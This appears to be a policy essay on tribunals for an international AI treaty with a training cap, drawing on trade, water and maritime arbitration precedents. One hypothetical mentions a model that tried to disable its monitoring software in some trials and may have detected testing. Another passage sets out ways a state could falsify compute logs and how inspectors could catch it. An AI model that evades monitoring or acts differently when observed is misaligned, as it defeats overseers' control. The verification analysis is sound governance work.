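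Korynevych also accused Russia of procedural manipulation over the arbitrators' departures, in remarks reprinted in BlackSeaNews' *Захоплення Росією українських кораблів у 2018 році*. The accusation is only partly fair. Russia's challenges caused the longest vacancy, and its objections took up most of another year. But two of the three arbitrators who heard the first challenges agreed with Russia, and the other vacancies came from a death, an illness and two further departures, as happens in long cases. The tribunal was incomplete for about 13 months in total.

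Russia also lost its say over who filled one of the seats by staying away. When Golitsyn died, it could choose another Russian to replace him. But it was no longer taking part when Vylegzhanin left, and Heidar appointed a replacement at Ukraine's request. None of the five arbitrators who will now decide the case is Russian.

### Who could judge the sample dispute?

B would have better grounds for challenging arbitrators than Russia had. Most people who have worked directly on very large training runs did so for a leading AI company or a government. Many academics in the field have company grants, free computing time, consulting contracts or shares. A ban on all such ties would exclude almost everyone who could follow the technical evidence without help. With no rule on ties, B could wait until the case was going badly and then object to a grant an arbitrator had received years earlier.

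An arbitrator's past opinions could also lead to objections. In 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. B might argue that an arbitrator who signed it had already accepted the fear behind the cap. The treaty should allow arbitrators to hold general opinions about AI, because experts without any would be hard to find, but it should disqualify anyone who has taken a public position on B's programme or A's accusation. The institute's declaration would probably fall between these two categories, since it condemned one of the parties, but over a different event.

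Experienced judges could hold most of the seats, alongside one or two AI specialists. Judges have fewer ties to AI companies than specialists do, though they may have more ties to governments.

The size of the roster depends on which states have joined the treaty. If the only members were the United States and China, the founding members of the draft treaty's Executive Council, a roster of people named by the parties would contain nobody neutral, so an outsider would have to add names. Suppose the Secretary-General of the Permanent Court of Arbitration adds 16 people from other countries, and each state may strike out two of them without giving reasons. If half of the remaining 12 are unavailable or have disqualifying ties, six are left, one more than needed to fill three neutral seats and provide two substitutes. Unlimited strikes would let either state block appointments, as was possible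 under NAFTA.

### What the appointment rules would have to say

The treaty would need something like these clauses:

- Roster: "Each party names up to four people, and the Secretary-General of the Permanent Court of Arbitration names 16 from states that are not parties. No party's approval is needed. Members remain on the roster until successors replace them."
- Deadlines: "The claimant names one arbitrator in its notice, and the respondent names another within three days. Within the same three days, the parties agree on three neutral arbitrators and two substitutes from the Secretary-General's list."
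- Fallback: "If any seat is empty after its deadline, or becomes empty later for any reason, the Secretary-General fills it within two days. If the Secretary-General cannot act or is a national of a party, the most senior eligible deputy does so. If nobody has acted after two more days, the registry draws a name by lot."
- Disclosure: "Everyone on the roster declares each year any jobs, shares, grants, free computing time and security clearances from the past five years, and any public statement about a party's AI programme. Arbitrators have no private contact with a party."
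- Challenges: "A party must object within three days of learning the relevant fact. The Secretary-General decides within five days, and the case continues in the meantime."

Under these rules, A would have a complete tribunal within five days, or seven if it came to drawing lots. In the slow version of the sample dispute, B would still be well short of the cap by then, because 1,000 chips need 29 days to reach it. The WTO's 30 days for choosing a panel would be too long even in that version. With 20,000 chips, B would reach the cap before its own deadline for naming an arbitrator, so a case that urgent would need judges already on duty.

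Such short deadlines are realistic only if the checks happen before a dispute begins, which is the purpose of the annual declarations. The declarations would also make late challenges harder. Russia objected to McRae and Wolfrum almost 21 months after their votes. If they had declared those votes at the time, Russia would have had to object in the spring of 2022, before the tribunal's first ruling on jurisdiction.

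Substitute arbitrators would follow the case from the start and take over if an arbitrator died, fell ill or resigned. Two substitutes might have saved the hearings planned for January and July 2026. They would add to the fees and give two more people access to B's secrets, and B would certainly raise the secrecy concern.

The Director-General in the draft by Scher and colleagues should not appoint the arbitrators, because that official runs the monitoring and would be choosing the people who judge the monitors' findings. The PCA's Secretary-General has no such stake, but a great power may still see any outside appointer as a risk. Drawing lots from the neutral names could be easier to accept, since no official would influence the choice. However, it might produce a tribunal with no technical member unless the treaty reserves a seat for one.

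## How do tribunals judge disputed science and secret evidence?

Once appointed, a tribunal in the sample dispute has to decide which government's engineers to believe, and most of the evidence will be on B's own computers. Trade tribunals have dealt with disputed science since the 1990s, mainly in cases about food. In these cases, a government bans a product as dangerous, and the exporting country replies that there is no real danger. Tribunals have mostly asked whether the government had a respectable scientific reason for the ban, without deciding which scientists are right. Governments have usually lost because they skipped part of the scientific work. Judges have found it much harder to deal with evidence that a state refuses to show.

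### The duty to assess a risk

WTO members have a separate agreement on food safety and on animal and plant health, usually called the SPS agreement (for "sanitary and phytosanitary"). It lets each government decide how much risk to accept, even if that means being stricter than the international standard. Three provisions limit what the government may then do:

- Article 2.2 of the WTO's *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures* requires a measure to rest on scientific principles, and forbids keeping it "without sufficient scientific evidence".
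- Article 5.1 requires the government to base the measure on an assessment of the risks. It may use one that another country or an international body carried out.
- Article 5.7 lets a government act provisionally if the evidence is insufficient. It must then look for more information and review the measure within a reasonable time.

Article 5.7 would suit AI, where governments may have to act before anyone understands a new model. But a temporary ban can easily become permanent if nobody does the follow-up research. Lang (2008) noted that the consequences of neglecting the duty to do this research were not entirely clear. A government might lose the protection of Article 5.7 altogether, or only have to start the research.

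### Hormones in beef

The most important case concerned six growth hormones. The European Communities (EC), as the EU was then known at the WTO, banned meat from cattle treated with them. The United States and Canada, where farmers used the hormones, complained in 1996.

The EC wanted the panel to defer to its scientific judgement. It relied on the WTO's anti-dumping rules, which require a panel to accept a government's findings of fact if the government established them properly and evaluated them without bias. In January 1998 the Appellate Body refused, because members had written that rule for anti-dumping cases only. It also rejected the opposite approach, a fresh assessment of the evidence, because panels are "poorly suited" to that work. It instead required panels to make an objective assessment of the facts, a standard between the two.

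The ruling still left governments a lot of discretion. They did not have to prove that a risk reached any minimum size, and they could follow a minority of scientists if those scientists were qualified and respected, especially where lives were at stake. They could also consider how people might misuse a product outside the laboratory.

The EC lost because its evidence did not support its ban. Most of the studies it cited found the hormones safe if farmers followed good veterinary practice. Others showed that the hormones could cause cancer, but had not examined the residues left in meat. One expert, George Lucier, estimated that one woman in a million would get breast cancer from eating treated meat. The Appellate Body calculated that this could mean up to 371 cases in the EU, but Lucier had not studied the residues either. The EC also feared that farmers would misuse the hormones, but it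 had never properly assessed that risk.

For the sixth hormone, MGA, the panel had almost no evidence. The United States and Canada declined to submit the assessments they knew of, saying they were confidential. The EC lost on that hormone too, so withholding the assessments did not harm the complainants' case.

### Four questions for a panel

The EC kept its ban and, from 1999, accepted retaliation. It commissioned more research, and in 2003 it adopted a new law that banned one hormone, oestradiol-17β, permanently and the other five provisionally. It then argued that it had complied and that the sanctions should end.

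When this second dispute reached the WTO Appellate Body in 2008, it set out what a panel may ask about a risk assessment:

1. What is the scientific basis for the measure?
2. Does it come from a qualified and respected source, and is it rigorous enough to count as legitimate science, even if most scientists disagree with it?
3. Is the reasoning objective and coherent, so that the evidence supports the conclusions?
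4. Do the results sufficiently justify the measure?

The panel had instead asked six experts for their views, then followed the majority or whoever seemed most specific and best supported. The Appellate Body thought this amounted to judging whether the EC was correct.

In the dispute over oestradiol, the EC believed that the hormone could damage DNA directly and that no safe dose could be identified. The United States and Canada believed that there was a safe dose and that the meat contained less than that. Vincent Cogliano, one of the panel's experts, said that the evidence had proved neither view and that each side was relying on an assumption. A panel that counts experts may reject the EC's assumption, while a panel that asks the four questions may well have to accept it.

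The Appellate Body also rejected the idea that an international standard proves there is enough evidence for every government. One that wants more protection than the standard provides may need different evidence, and new studies can cast doubt on old conclusions.

All this helped the EC, but it did not settle the dispute. The Appellate Body overturned the findings against the new ban, then found that it could not decide for itself whether the ban was lawful, so the sanctions could continue. In 2009, 13 years into the dispute and with no tribunal having decided whether the new ban was lawful, the United States and the EC made a deal that gave American producers a larger quota for hormone-free beef.

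### Apples and the meaning of "negligible"

Australia had kept out New Zealand's apples since 1921, mainly because it feared fire blight, a bacterial disease of fruit trees. In 2006 it agreed to admit them under strict conditions. New Zealand challenged the conditions, and in 2010 the Appellate Body ruled against Australia.

In a long and detailed risk assessment, Australia's experts divided the path from a New Zealand orchard to an infected Australian tree into steps and gave each a probability. Where data were missing, they used their judgement. Australia argued that a panel should accept such judgements if they fell within the range that scientists would consider legitimate. The Appellate Body replied that this test applied only to the underlying science. The reasoning built on that science had to be objective and coherent at each important step, and the experts had not explained how they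 reached many of their figures.

One problem with the assessment was arithmetical. For events with a "negligible" likelihood, it used a range from zero to one in a million and treated every value in the range as equally likely, which gives an average of one in two million. If a country imports 100 million apples a year, that average implies 50 such events a year. The true number might be close to zero, in which case the method greatly overstated the risk.

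Australia began admitting New Zealand apples in 2011. Its case is a warning to anyone who estimates the probability of an AI catastrophe, for which data are scarcer and experts' estimates differ far more.

### Fish after Fukushima

South Korea restricted Japanese seafood after the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011. In 2013 it banned all fishery products from eight Japanese prefectures, and it required extra tests on other Japanese food if inspectors found traces of caesium or iodine. Japan complained in 2015.

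The panel consulted experts and agreed with Japan that testing for caesium alone would keep consumers' exposure below 1 millisievert a year, the limit Korea used. It therefore found Korea's restrictions stricter than necessary. The Appellate Body reversed this finding in April 2019 because the panel had measured Japan's alternative against that limit and largely ignored Korea's other two aims. Korea also wanted to keep radioactivity in food at ordinary environmental levels, and as low as reasonably achievable.

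The panel had also found that Korea discriminated against Japan, reasoning that Japanese and other food contained similarly low levels of radioactivity. The Appellate Body reversed that finding too, saying that the panel should have considered possible contamination near the damaged plant as well as the levels measured in food.

The Appellate Body never found that Korea's main restrictions were scientifically justified. Korea kept them because the panel had misread how much safety Korea wanted. A government that restricts AI should therefore state its aims carefully and avoid reducing them to one number.

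### Corn and sandeel

Two later cases show that tribunals outside the WTO ask similar questions. In February 2023 Mexico banned genetically modified corn in dough and tortillas, and told its agencies to phase it out of other food and animal feed. Mexico argued that its people eat far more corn than people in most countries, often with little processing, and that modified corn threatened native varieties. To support this, Mexico relied on a large collection of studies assembled by its national science council.

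A USMCA panel ruled for the United States on all seven claims on 20 December 2024. Mexico's concerns might have been reasonable, but it had collected studies without assessing the risks from the corn it was restricting. The EC had made a similar mistake with hormones. Mexico withdrew the measures in early February 2025. It had a strong reason to, since American corn exports to Mexico were worth $5.6 billion in 2024, according to USTR's *United States Welcomes Mexico’s Actions Towards Resolving USMCA Biotech Corn Dispute*.

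The United Kingdom did better on the science when the EU challenged its ban on sandeel fishing. The UK closed its North Sea waters to the fishery in March 2024 to leave more food for seabirds such as puffins and kittiwakes. Its trade agreement with the EU requires such measures to be based on the "best available scientific advice".

For English waters, government scientists used a computer model of the North Sea food web that had originally taken researchers six years to build. They updated its data and simulated a full closure, and the model predicted 7% more seabirds by weight in about ten years. The EU objected that, among other flaws, the model lumped sandeel of different ages together and did not account for where the birds feed.

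In the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Ruling* (2025), the arbitrators said the 7% figure was probably too high but accepted the model as scientific advice. They required such advice to be objective, transparent, methodical and based on evidence. "Available" advice included anything the government could reasonably have obtained, so a government could not protect itself by failing to ask. A challenger did not have to build a rival model but had to show very serious flaws.

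The UK lost on English waters for a different reason. The EU had a right of full access until 30 June 2026, and there was no evidence that British ministers had weighed that right or considered whether the closure was too urgent to wait. The arbitrators therefore found that the ministers had not given proper regard to proportionality. They upheld the Scottish closure on both grounds.

The UK Government promised to comply in good faith, but said the ruling did not oblige it to reopen English waters. About two weeks after the ruling, its officials wrote new advice for ministers, which the UK Government (2025) later published. A finding like this may lead to new documents but little change in policy, because ministers can weigh the missing factor and reach the same decision.

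### Choosing and questioning the experts

Judges need scientists to help them understand disputed scientific evidence, and the second hormones case shows how hard it is to find ones the parties will accept. The panel asked international organisations and the parties for names and received 71. Forty of these people were available, and 35 sent in their details. The parties objected to all but one of the 35, for example because they worked for a government, had taken money from drug companies or knew too little about the subject.

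The panel chose six experts, sent them 62 written questions, and then met them together with the parties. Two of the six, Jacques Boisseau and Alan Boobis, wrote many of the replies, 59 and 45 respectively. Both had helped lead the international committee whose safety assessments the EC was attacking. The panel thought this made them especially useful.

The Appellate Body disagreed. It accepted that experts may hold strong views, but these two were in effect comparing the EC's work with their own. Boisseau repeatedly used the committee's conclusions as the benchmark. The Appellate Body held that consulting them had denied the EC a fair process. The WTO (2008) reported that the EC welcomed the ruling because a government could now challenge an international standard without the people who wrote it advising the panel. The same rule would exclude people who wrote an AI safety test from advising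 on whether the test is sound.

The International Court of Justice (ICJ) has usually left the parties to call their own experts. When Australia challenged Japan's whaling programme in the Antarctic, lawyers cross-examined scientists from both sides in 2013. Japan's expert acknowledged that Japanese scientists had not always explained clearly how they decided the number of whales to kill. The next year the Court ruled against Japan, partly because it could not see how the numbers followed from the research aims. Cross-examination worked well there because the judges only had to notice that an explanation was missing, without settling a question of biology.

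### Mines in the Corfu Channel

A tribunal cannot examine a government's reasoning if the government keeps the evidence to itself. This problem arose in the ICJ's first case. On 22 October 1946, two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than forty sailors died. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines, and Albania held any records that existed.

The Court held in 1949 that a state in Britain's position could rely more freely on indirect evidence because Albania alone controlled its territory, but the inferences still had to leave no reasonable doubt. The Court sent naval experts to the coast, and they concluded that Albanian lookouts would have seen anyone laying the mines. The judges decided that Albania must have known about the minefield and should have warned the ships.

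In November 1946 the Royal Navy swept the Corfu Channel for mines without Albania's permission. The International Court of Justice ruled that the sweep violated Albania's sovereignty, but still used what the navy found as evidence. A state that hacked into a data centre might hope that a tribunal would likewise use the evidence, even if it ruled the hack unlawful.

The Court asked Britain for naval orders that might have shown whether its ships had been sent to provoke Albania, and Britain refused, citing naval secrecy. The judges drew no conclusion from the refusal and looked instead at how the ships had behaved.

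### Serbia's defence records

The Court was just as cautious in Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia, decided in 2007. Bosnia wanted the full minutes of Yugoslavia's Supreme Defence Council, which was in charge of the army. It hoped they would show how far Belgrade had directed the Bosnian Serb forces that killed more than 7,000 men and boys at Srebrenica in 1995.

Serbia had given the minutes to the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which had agreed to keep parts of them secret on national security grounds. Bosnia had only the censored version. It asked the ICJ to demand the rest, but the judges declined, saying that Bosnia had plenty of other evidence. They then found that Serbia had failed to prevent the genocide but had not committed it or been complicit in it. The Court's vice-president, Awn Al-Khasawneh, dissented and argued that the missing passages would probably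 have helped answer the central questions.

The criticism is persuasive because the Court demanded fully conclusive proof of the gravest charges but did not ask for documents that might have provided it.

The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had a better method for handling secret evidence. In 1997 its appeal judges rejected Croatia's claim that a state could withhold documents simply by citing national security. They suggested that the state could black out irrelevant passages and one judge could then read the documents in private. But the Security Council had given that tribunal binding powers, while an AI tribunal would have only the powers granted by its treaty.

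### Locked rooms in the aircraft cases

In the long dispute over subsidies to Airbus and Boeing, the WTO developed detailed rules to protect business secrets. The most sensitive material, such as prices and sales forecasts, stayed on offline computers in locked rooms. Only approved people could read it, and they could not take copies. The published reports had blanks in place of the sensitive figures.

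Simpler protection is enough for most cases. In the UK-Sandeel arbitration, each side had seven days to mark confidential passages before the ruling became public, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Publication of Ruling in Arbitration Concerning UK-Sandeel* (2025).

These rules mainly protect information from competitors and the public. Approved lawyers and advisers for the other government can still read it, because WTO rules forbid a party to discuss the case privately with the panel. That was acceptable for aircraft prices, but B would be very unlikely to let A's advisers read the logs of a military computing cluster, even under tight security.

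### When silence counts against a state

A tribunal draws an adverse inference when it concludes that missing evidence would have harmed the state that withheld it. The clearest WTO ruling on such inferences came in a dispute in which Brazil accused Canada of subsidising regional jets. Canada refused to give the panel details of how it had financed one sale. In 1999 the Appellate Body held that governments must answer a panel's requests for information and that a panel may draw adverse inferences if they do not. It said it might well have drawn one itself in this case, but it did not overturn the panel's decision not to.

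Under the WTO's subsidies agreement, panels hearing some claims should draw adverse inferences if a party does not cooperate. Arbitrators often also look to the International Bar Association's rules on evidence, which let them draw such an inference if a party does not produce a document and gives no satisfactory explanation. But the same rules let them excuse a party from producing material that a government has classified as secret.

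In practice, a tribunal is most likely to draw an adverse inference if:

- it asked for something specific
- the state almost certainly has it
- the state has no good reason to refuse, or has turned down a secure way of showing it
- other evidence already points the same way

The last condition matters most, because a refusal can strengthen a nearly proved case but rarely proves one by itself. A treaty that copied the WTO's security exception would add a difficulty, because B would argue that using its right to withhold information cannot count as evidence of guilt.

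### Contested safety tests in the sample dispute

Suppose A complains about the secret run and also bans a commercial model made in B. In A's tests, the model tried to switch off its monitoring software in 3 of 200 trials. B's laboratory ran 1,000 trials and saw no attempts. If both laboratories had run the same test on the same model, the chance that all three attempts would occur in A's trials would be about 1 in 220, so the tests or the models probably differed. A may have given the model more tools, or B's version may have detected that it was being tested.

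The ban would fare differently depending on how closely the tribunal looked at A's judgement:

| Approach | What A would have to show | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Total deference | It followed its own procedures | A wins |
| The four questions of 2008 | A qualified laboratory ran a rigorous test on this model, and the results justify a ban | A probably wins |
| The apples ruling | The same, with reasons for each step from three failures to a risk of serious harm | A loses if it guessed the important numbers |
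| A provisional measure | The evidence is insufficient, and A is doing more tests | A wins for a limited time |
| The sandeel ruling | It could not reasonably have obtained better advice, and it considered B's rights | A may lose if it never asked for B's results |
| A fresh assessment | The tribunal's own experts reach the same conclusion | Depends mostly on which test they copy |

General research on deceptive AI would not justify A's ban under most of these approaches, just as general research on hormones and cancer did not justify the EC's. A would need evidence about this model, and perhaps about the version on sale. Developers can update a model every few weeks, so the treaty should specify when results from earlier versions still count.

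A provisional ban seems to suit a new model best. It would let A act at once on three worrying trials, but A would have to repeat them by a fixed deadline, say 60 days, and give B the details needed to reproduce them. If A missed the deadline, the ban would end.

Disputed science would matter little in a case about the training cap, because B accepted the limit when it joined the treaty and can't defend a breach by showing that the model was safe. It would matter more where the treaty leaves a choice to officials, for example if the technical body refused an exception for a medical model.

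### Checking logs that B calls secret

A's claim about the secret run depends on B's computing logs. B might let neutral experts see them if A could not. The tribunal could order these steps:

1. B gives the registry a digital fingerprint of the logs, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed them.
2. The experts read the logs in a locked room at B's site, on a computer with no network connection.
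3. They choose hours at random and repeat samples of the recorded work, as Scher and Thiergart suggested for declared jobs.
4. They tell the parties only the total number of operations and whether the records were consistent.

The fingerprint would not show that B had not falsified the logs before making it. To show that, B would have to send fingerprints regularly while the chips were running, before anyone complained.

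Random checks could catch a crude forgery. Suppose B's 1,000 chips had run for 27 days, or 648 hours, at 45% utilisation, putting them 4% over the cap. To hide this by recording the chips as idle, B would have to falsify at least 24 hours of logs. If the experts checked 75 hours chosen at random, they would have about a 95% chance of including at least one falsified hour.

A careful forger would instead lower the logged figure for every hour by 4%. The experts would then need to measure each hour more accurately than that, which may not be possible. The logs would also omit any chips that B never connected to the logging system, so the experts would have to compare the logs with purchase records and electricity use. A thousand Nvidia H100 chips can draw about 700 kilowatts before cooling, so a site that reported a thousand chips but used several times that much power would need an explanation.

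If B refused all of this, an ordinary adverse inference would not help A much, because the tribunal would still need a number. The treaty could set a default, for example that the chips ran at 60% of their maximum speed unless the state showed otherwise. In the 27-day case that gives about 1.4 × 10^24 operations, well over the cap. If B had run them at 40%, it could clear itself by opening the logs to the experts. A would still have to prove how many chips there were and how long they ran.

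A's proof of those facts may come from a spy or an intercepted message that A will not reveal to B. The tribunal should not rely on evidence that B has had no chance to answer. But A could pass the information to the inspectors as a tip about where to look, and the tribunal could then rely on what they found.

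## Can technical questions be split from legal ones, as in the Indus Waters Treaty?

Experts can advise a WTO panel, but the panel makes the decision. Under the Indus Waters Treaty of 1960, by contrast, an engineer can give India and Pakistan a binding answer to a technical question, while a court of arbitration hears the legal ones. Drafters of an AI treaty might want the same arrangement, since many disputes over a training cap would depend on measurement. The Indus arrangement produced clear results in 2007 and 2013. But in 2016 the two governments took disputes over the same two dams to different bodies, and they still disagree about which body should have heard them.

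### Questions, differences and disputes

The Indus and its main tributaries flow through India before they reach Pakistan. The World Bank offered in 1951 to help the two countries share the rivers, and they signed the treaty in 1960. It gives India the three eastern rivers and Pakistan the three western ones, the Indus, the Jhelum and the Chenab. India may still build hydroelectric plants on the western rivers if the plants run on the natural flow and store little water. The treaty limits their design in detail, because a dam with a large reservoir and low gates would let India hold back water in the dry season or release a flood.

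The treaty has a different name for a disagreement at each stage:

| Name | Who handles it | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | The Permanent Indus Commission, with one commissioner from each country | The treaty's meaning or application, or a possible breach | An agreement, if the commissioners reach one |
| Difference | A neutral expert, who is a highly qualified engineer | 23 listed technical points, including the design of dams | A binding decision |
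| Dispute | A court of arbitration with seven members | Anything not on the list, or anything the expert passes on | A binding award |

Most disagreements never leave the first stage. The commission had met 118 times by May 2022 and settled many of them.

If the commissioners cannot agree, Article IX, reproduced in full in the Court of Arbitration's *Award on the Competence of the Court* (2023), determines where the matter goes. A difference goes to a neutral expert if it is on the list "in the opinion of either Commissioner" and either one requests this. It becomes a dispute if it is not on the list, or if the expert thinks a court should hear it.

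Each government names two members of the court. If the governments cannot agree on the other three (a chair, an engineer and an international lawyer), outside office-holders choose them. In the current case, those office-holders were the President of the World Bank, the head of Imperial College London and the Chief Justice of the United States. The Permanent Court of Arbitration (PCA) is only the secretariat, although newspapers often credit it with the rulings.

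### Baglihar and Kishenganga

The first neutral expert ruled on Baglihar, an Indian dam on the Chenab. Pakistan thought it stored too much water and had gates that were too low, and it asked for an expert in January 2005. The World Bank appointed Raymond Lafitte, a Swiss engineer. In February 2007 Lafitte accepted the gates, because the Chenab carries large floods and a great deal of sediment, but told India to change other parts of the design:

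| Feature | India's design | Lafitte's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Pondage, the water a plant may store and release to suit demand | 37.5 million cubic metres | 32.56 million cubic metres |
| Height of the dam above the full water level | 4.5 metres | 3 metres |
| Position of the intakes that feed the turbines | 818 metres above sea level | 821 metres above sea level |

Pakistan had wanted only 6.22 million cubic metres of pondage, so India got most of what it asked for. Both governments accepted the decision.

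The second case was about Kishenganga, a plant that takes water from one tributary of the Jhelum and returns it to the river system by another route. This left less water for a plant that Pakistan was building downstream. In 2009 Pakistan's commissioner divided the country's complaints into three technical ones and two legal ones. Pakistan asked for a court in 2010, and India named two of the court's members and took part.

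The court ruled in 2013 that India could divert the water but had to leave at least 9 cubic metres a second in the original river, or the whole flow if it was less. It also barred India from lowering the reservoir below its normal operating range to flush out sediment, except in an unforeseen emergency.

The court's ban on flushing was hard to reconcile with Lafitte's Baglihar decision. Lafitte had read the treaty in the light of modern engineering, and modern engineers often flush sediment through low gates. The court thought the treaty's limits on storage ruled this out. It left the Baglihar decision in place and applied the ban to Kishenganga and to future plants. Lafitte, an engineer, and the court gave different answers on much the same subject because he could not judge the gates without first deciding what the treaty allowed.

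### Two requests about the same dams

Pakistan also objected to the design of Kishenganga's storage, gates and intakes, and to similar features at Ratle, a larger plant that India is building on the Chenab. In 2015 Pakistan proposed a neutral expert, but on 19 August 2016 it requested a court instead. India asked for an expert on 4 October. The two requests included some essentially identical questions, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Court of Arbitration Renders its Award on Competence* (2023).

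The World Bank's part in appointments is supposed to be administrative. But in December 2016 it paused both processes, warning that two cases could produce contradictory results. The pause lasted more than five years, during which Kishenganga began producing power. In October 2022 the Bank went ahead with both requests, appointing Michel Lino, a French dam engineer, as neutral expert and Sean Murphy, an American law professor, as chair of the court.

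### India's case against the court

India refused to name any members, so the court has only five. India also refused to appear, but in December 2022 it explained its objections in a letter to the World Bank, and the court treated the letter as a formal challenge.

India mainly argued that a court can hear a difference over the design of hydroelectric plants only if both commissioners agree or the expert passes it on. Plant design is on the expert's list, and under Article IX one commissioner's opinion is enough to send a listed difference to an expert. India also relied on Article IX(6), under which the court procedure does not apply to a difference "while it is being dealt with by a Neutral Expert".

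The court unanimously rejected these arguments in July 2023. It held that an expert has priority only if a commissioner has requested one, and Pakistan had filed its case 46 days before India made its request. In the court's view, Article IX(6) can prevent a court case from starting but does not stop one already under way.

India had other objections. The two commissioners had never written the joint report that should come before a court case. The court replied that a government may go ahead if the report is unduly delayed, and that the two sides had held real negotiations in July 2016. India also thought the World Bank had set up the court improperly, but the court found no fault in the appointments. Finally, India denied that the court could rule on its own validity, but the treaty clearly gives the court power to decide "all questions relating to its competence".

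India's argument that the expert should come first is better than its boycott of the court might suggest. The treaty's list of technical questions means little if a government can avoid the expert by going to the court first. In *Indus Waters Treaty 1960*, Saxena (2023), a former Indian commissioner, defends the boycott as a matter of principle, since India considers the court itself a breach of the treaty. But if the expert always came first, a government could halt a court case at any time by calling the subject technical and requesting an expert. The drafters listed the technical questions but included no rule for when the two governments want different bodies.

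### How the two bodies divided the work

The court offered to coordinate with Lino in February 2023. India objected, and Lino declined. The court then decided to begin with the general meaning of the treaty's design rules, a question Lino had not been asked to decide, and to leave the two plants for later.

Lino ruled in January 2025, almost 27 months after his appointment, that all of India's questions were on the technical list, so he could hear the case. He also thought the court's questions were "at a higher level" and would not settle the details of the two plants, according to the Court of Arbitration's *Supplemental Award on the Competence of the Court* (2025).

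On 8 August 2025 the court issued its main ruling on the design rules. India must let the western rivers flow, and the court reads the exceptions for power plants strictly, even where good engineering practice would favour a different design. This differs considerably from Lafitte's approach in 2007. The court also ranked its own awards above experts' decisions. Its awards control what later experts and courts may decide, while an expert's decision binds both governments and any court only for the plant in question, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Court of Arbitration Renders an Award on Issues of General Interpretation* (2025).

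The dispute over pondage shows why the expert needed the court's help. India may build up to twice the pondage that a plant needs for "firm power", the output it can sustain when the river is at a historically low level. That amount depends on when the plant is supposed to run. Suppose the river carries 100 cubic metres a second, and ignore the water that India must release downstream each day:

| Assumed timetable | Pondage needed | Legal maximum |
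|---|---|---|
| Store for 12 hours, run for 12 | 4.32 million cubic metres | 8.64 million cubic metres |
| Store for 18 hours, run for 6 | 6.48 million cubic metres | 12.96 million cubic metres |

An engineer can do this calculation easily, but somebody must first decide which timetable India may assume. On 15 May 2026 the court ruled that the projection must be "realistic, well-founded, and defensible" and match how the plant will actually run. India may not choose a timetable just to justify a larger reservoir. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Court of Arbitration Renders Award Concerning Maximum Pondage* (2026) adds that a timetable is presumed acceptable if the plant supplies power at peak demand.

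Lino had planned his timetable around this ruling. He let both governments comment on the 2025 award and set a date in April 2026 for further arguments about pondage. A letter sent on his behalf that month also allowed Pakistan to show the court a confidential document from his case (Permanent Court of Arbitration, 2026). Even without formal coordination, the court was explaining the rules that Lino, the engineer, was preparing to apply.

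### The treaty "in abeyance"

On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan and announced the next day that it would hold the treaty "in abeyance" until Pakistan credibly gave up its support for cross-border terrorism. In a letter on 24 April, India added that the population had changed since 1960, that it needed more clean energy, and that Pakistan had refused to renegotiate. Pakistan denied supporting terrorism and said it had always been willing to talk.

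In June 2025 the court held that the announcement did not affect its competence, which depended on the position when Pakistan filed its case in 2016. It quoted a 1972 International Court of Justice judgment in an aviation dispute between India and Pakistan, in which the judges pointed out that a state could otherwise escape any tribunal by announcing that the treaty no longer applied. The arbitrators in Ukraine's Black Sea case later used the same filing-date rule against Russia.

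India itself had brought the case before Lino, though it had never appeared before the court. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Indus Waters Treaty Neutral Expert Proceedings* (2026), dated 2 January, describes how India stopped taking part. In May and June 2025, India asked Lino to suspend the case. He refused, because a suspension would have let one government decide when the case stopped and started. India told him in July and August that it would no longer take part. It missed a five-day meeting in Vienna in November and did not comment on the transcript afterwards. Lino has said that India may return at any time, and he keeps it informed.

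India does not seem to have returned since. The Permanent Court of Arbitration (PCA) case page, *Indus Waters Treaty Neutral Expert Proceedings (India v. Pakistan)*, still lists two Indian officials and India's lead counsel, but it lists India's designated representative only until September 2025 and names no successor. A PCA notice published on 31 July 2026 mentions applications by Pakistan, a fifth meeting and a modelling exercise, but no return by India.

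The court ruled on the abeyance itself on 31 August 2026. It found unanimously that the treaty remains fully in force, since only a new treaty between the two countries can end it. ThePrint's *Indus Waters Treaty & Hague ruling* (2026) reports how it dealt with the possible justifications:

| Possible justification | The court's answer |
|---|---|
| Sovereignty | It does not entitle a state to suspend a treaty |
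| Pakistan refused to renegotiate | The treaty does not require it to, and letters showed that it was willing to discuss changes |
| Pakistan obstructed Indian dams | The treaty allows it to object and to bring cases |
| Pakistan supported terrorism | Even if true, this would not be a serious breach of a treaty about water |
| Circumstances have changed | The changes were foreseeable, or did not radically alter India's obligations |
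| Armed conflict | There was none at the time, and a treaty of this kind would continue during one |
| Countermeasure, a temporary breach in answer to another state's breach | India had not met the conditions |

India had not used most of these legal labels. It consistently said "abeyance" rather than "suspension", so the court had to work out possible defences from letters and speeches. The answer on terrorism is legally sound, but it does little to address India's political argument that a treaty based on goodwill cannot survive attacks from across the border.

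### Concrete at Ratle

India kept building while the legal questions went on. Dividing the work between the expert and the court created a practical problem, because Lino, the expert, was going to judge the design of Ratle but could not stop construction. In February 2025 Pakistan asked him to obtain a promise that India would not begin part of the concreting until he had visited the site again. He refused in April because the treaty lets him organise his own proceedings but not control a dam. He warned India that it might have to alter finished work.

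India planned to pour concrete up to the sill of the dam's low gates between 14 December 2025 and 31 January 2027. Pakistan told Lino that undoing the work afterwards would be "difficult, expensive and potentially impossible", and asked him to rule on part of the design early. He refused, and Permanent Court of Arbitration (2025), a letter of 18 December, gives his reasons. The parts of a dam affect one another, and he thought that deciding on some before he had settled the pondage could ruin the quality of his decision. At the time, he expected to finish in January 2027, but the date later moved to July.

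Pakistan turned to the court in March 2026. The court held a three-day hearing in April, which India did not attend, and issued its order with the ruling of 31 August. The order bars India from pouring concrete above set levels in the dam wall or the power intake, and requires it to report any change to its construction schedule. The limits on concrete last until 90 days after Lino's final decision (Ahmed and Saaliq, 2026, *Hague arbitration panel says India must honor water-sharing treaty with Pakistan*). The court turned down two other requests from Pakistan as unnecessary.

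The court was therefore using its own power to protect a case before another body. That was a sensible way to fill the gap, but the order took about five months, and by then, according to India's schedule, workers had been pouring concrete for more than eight months. If India had accepted only the expert and no court had existed, nobody could have given the order.

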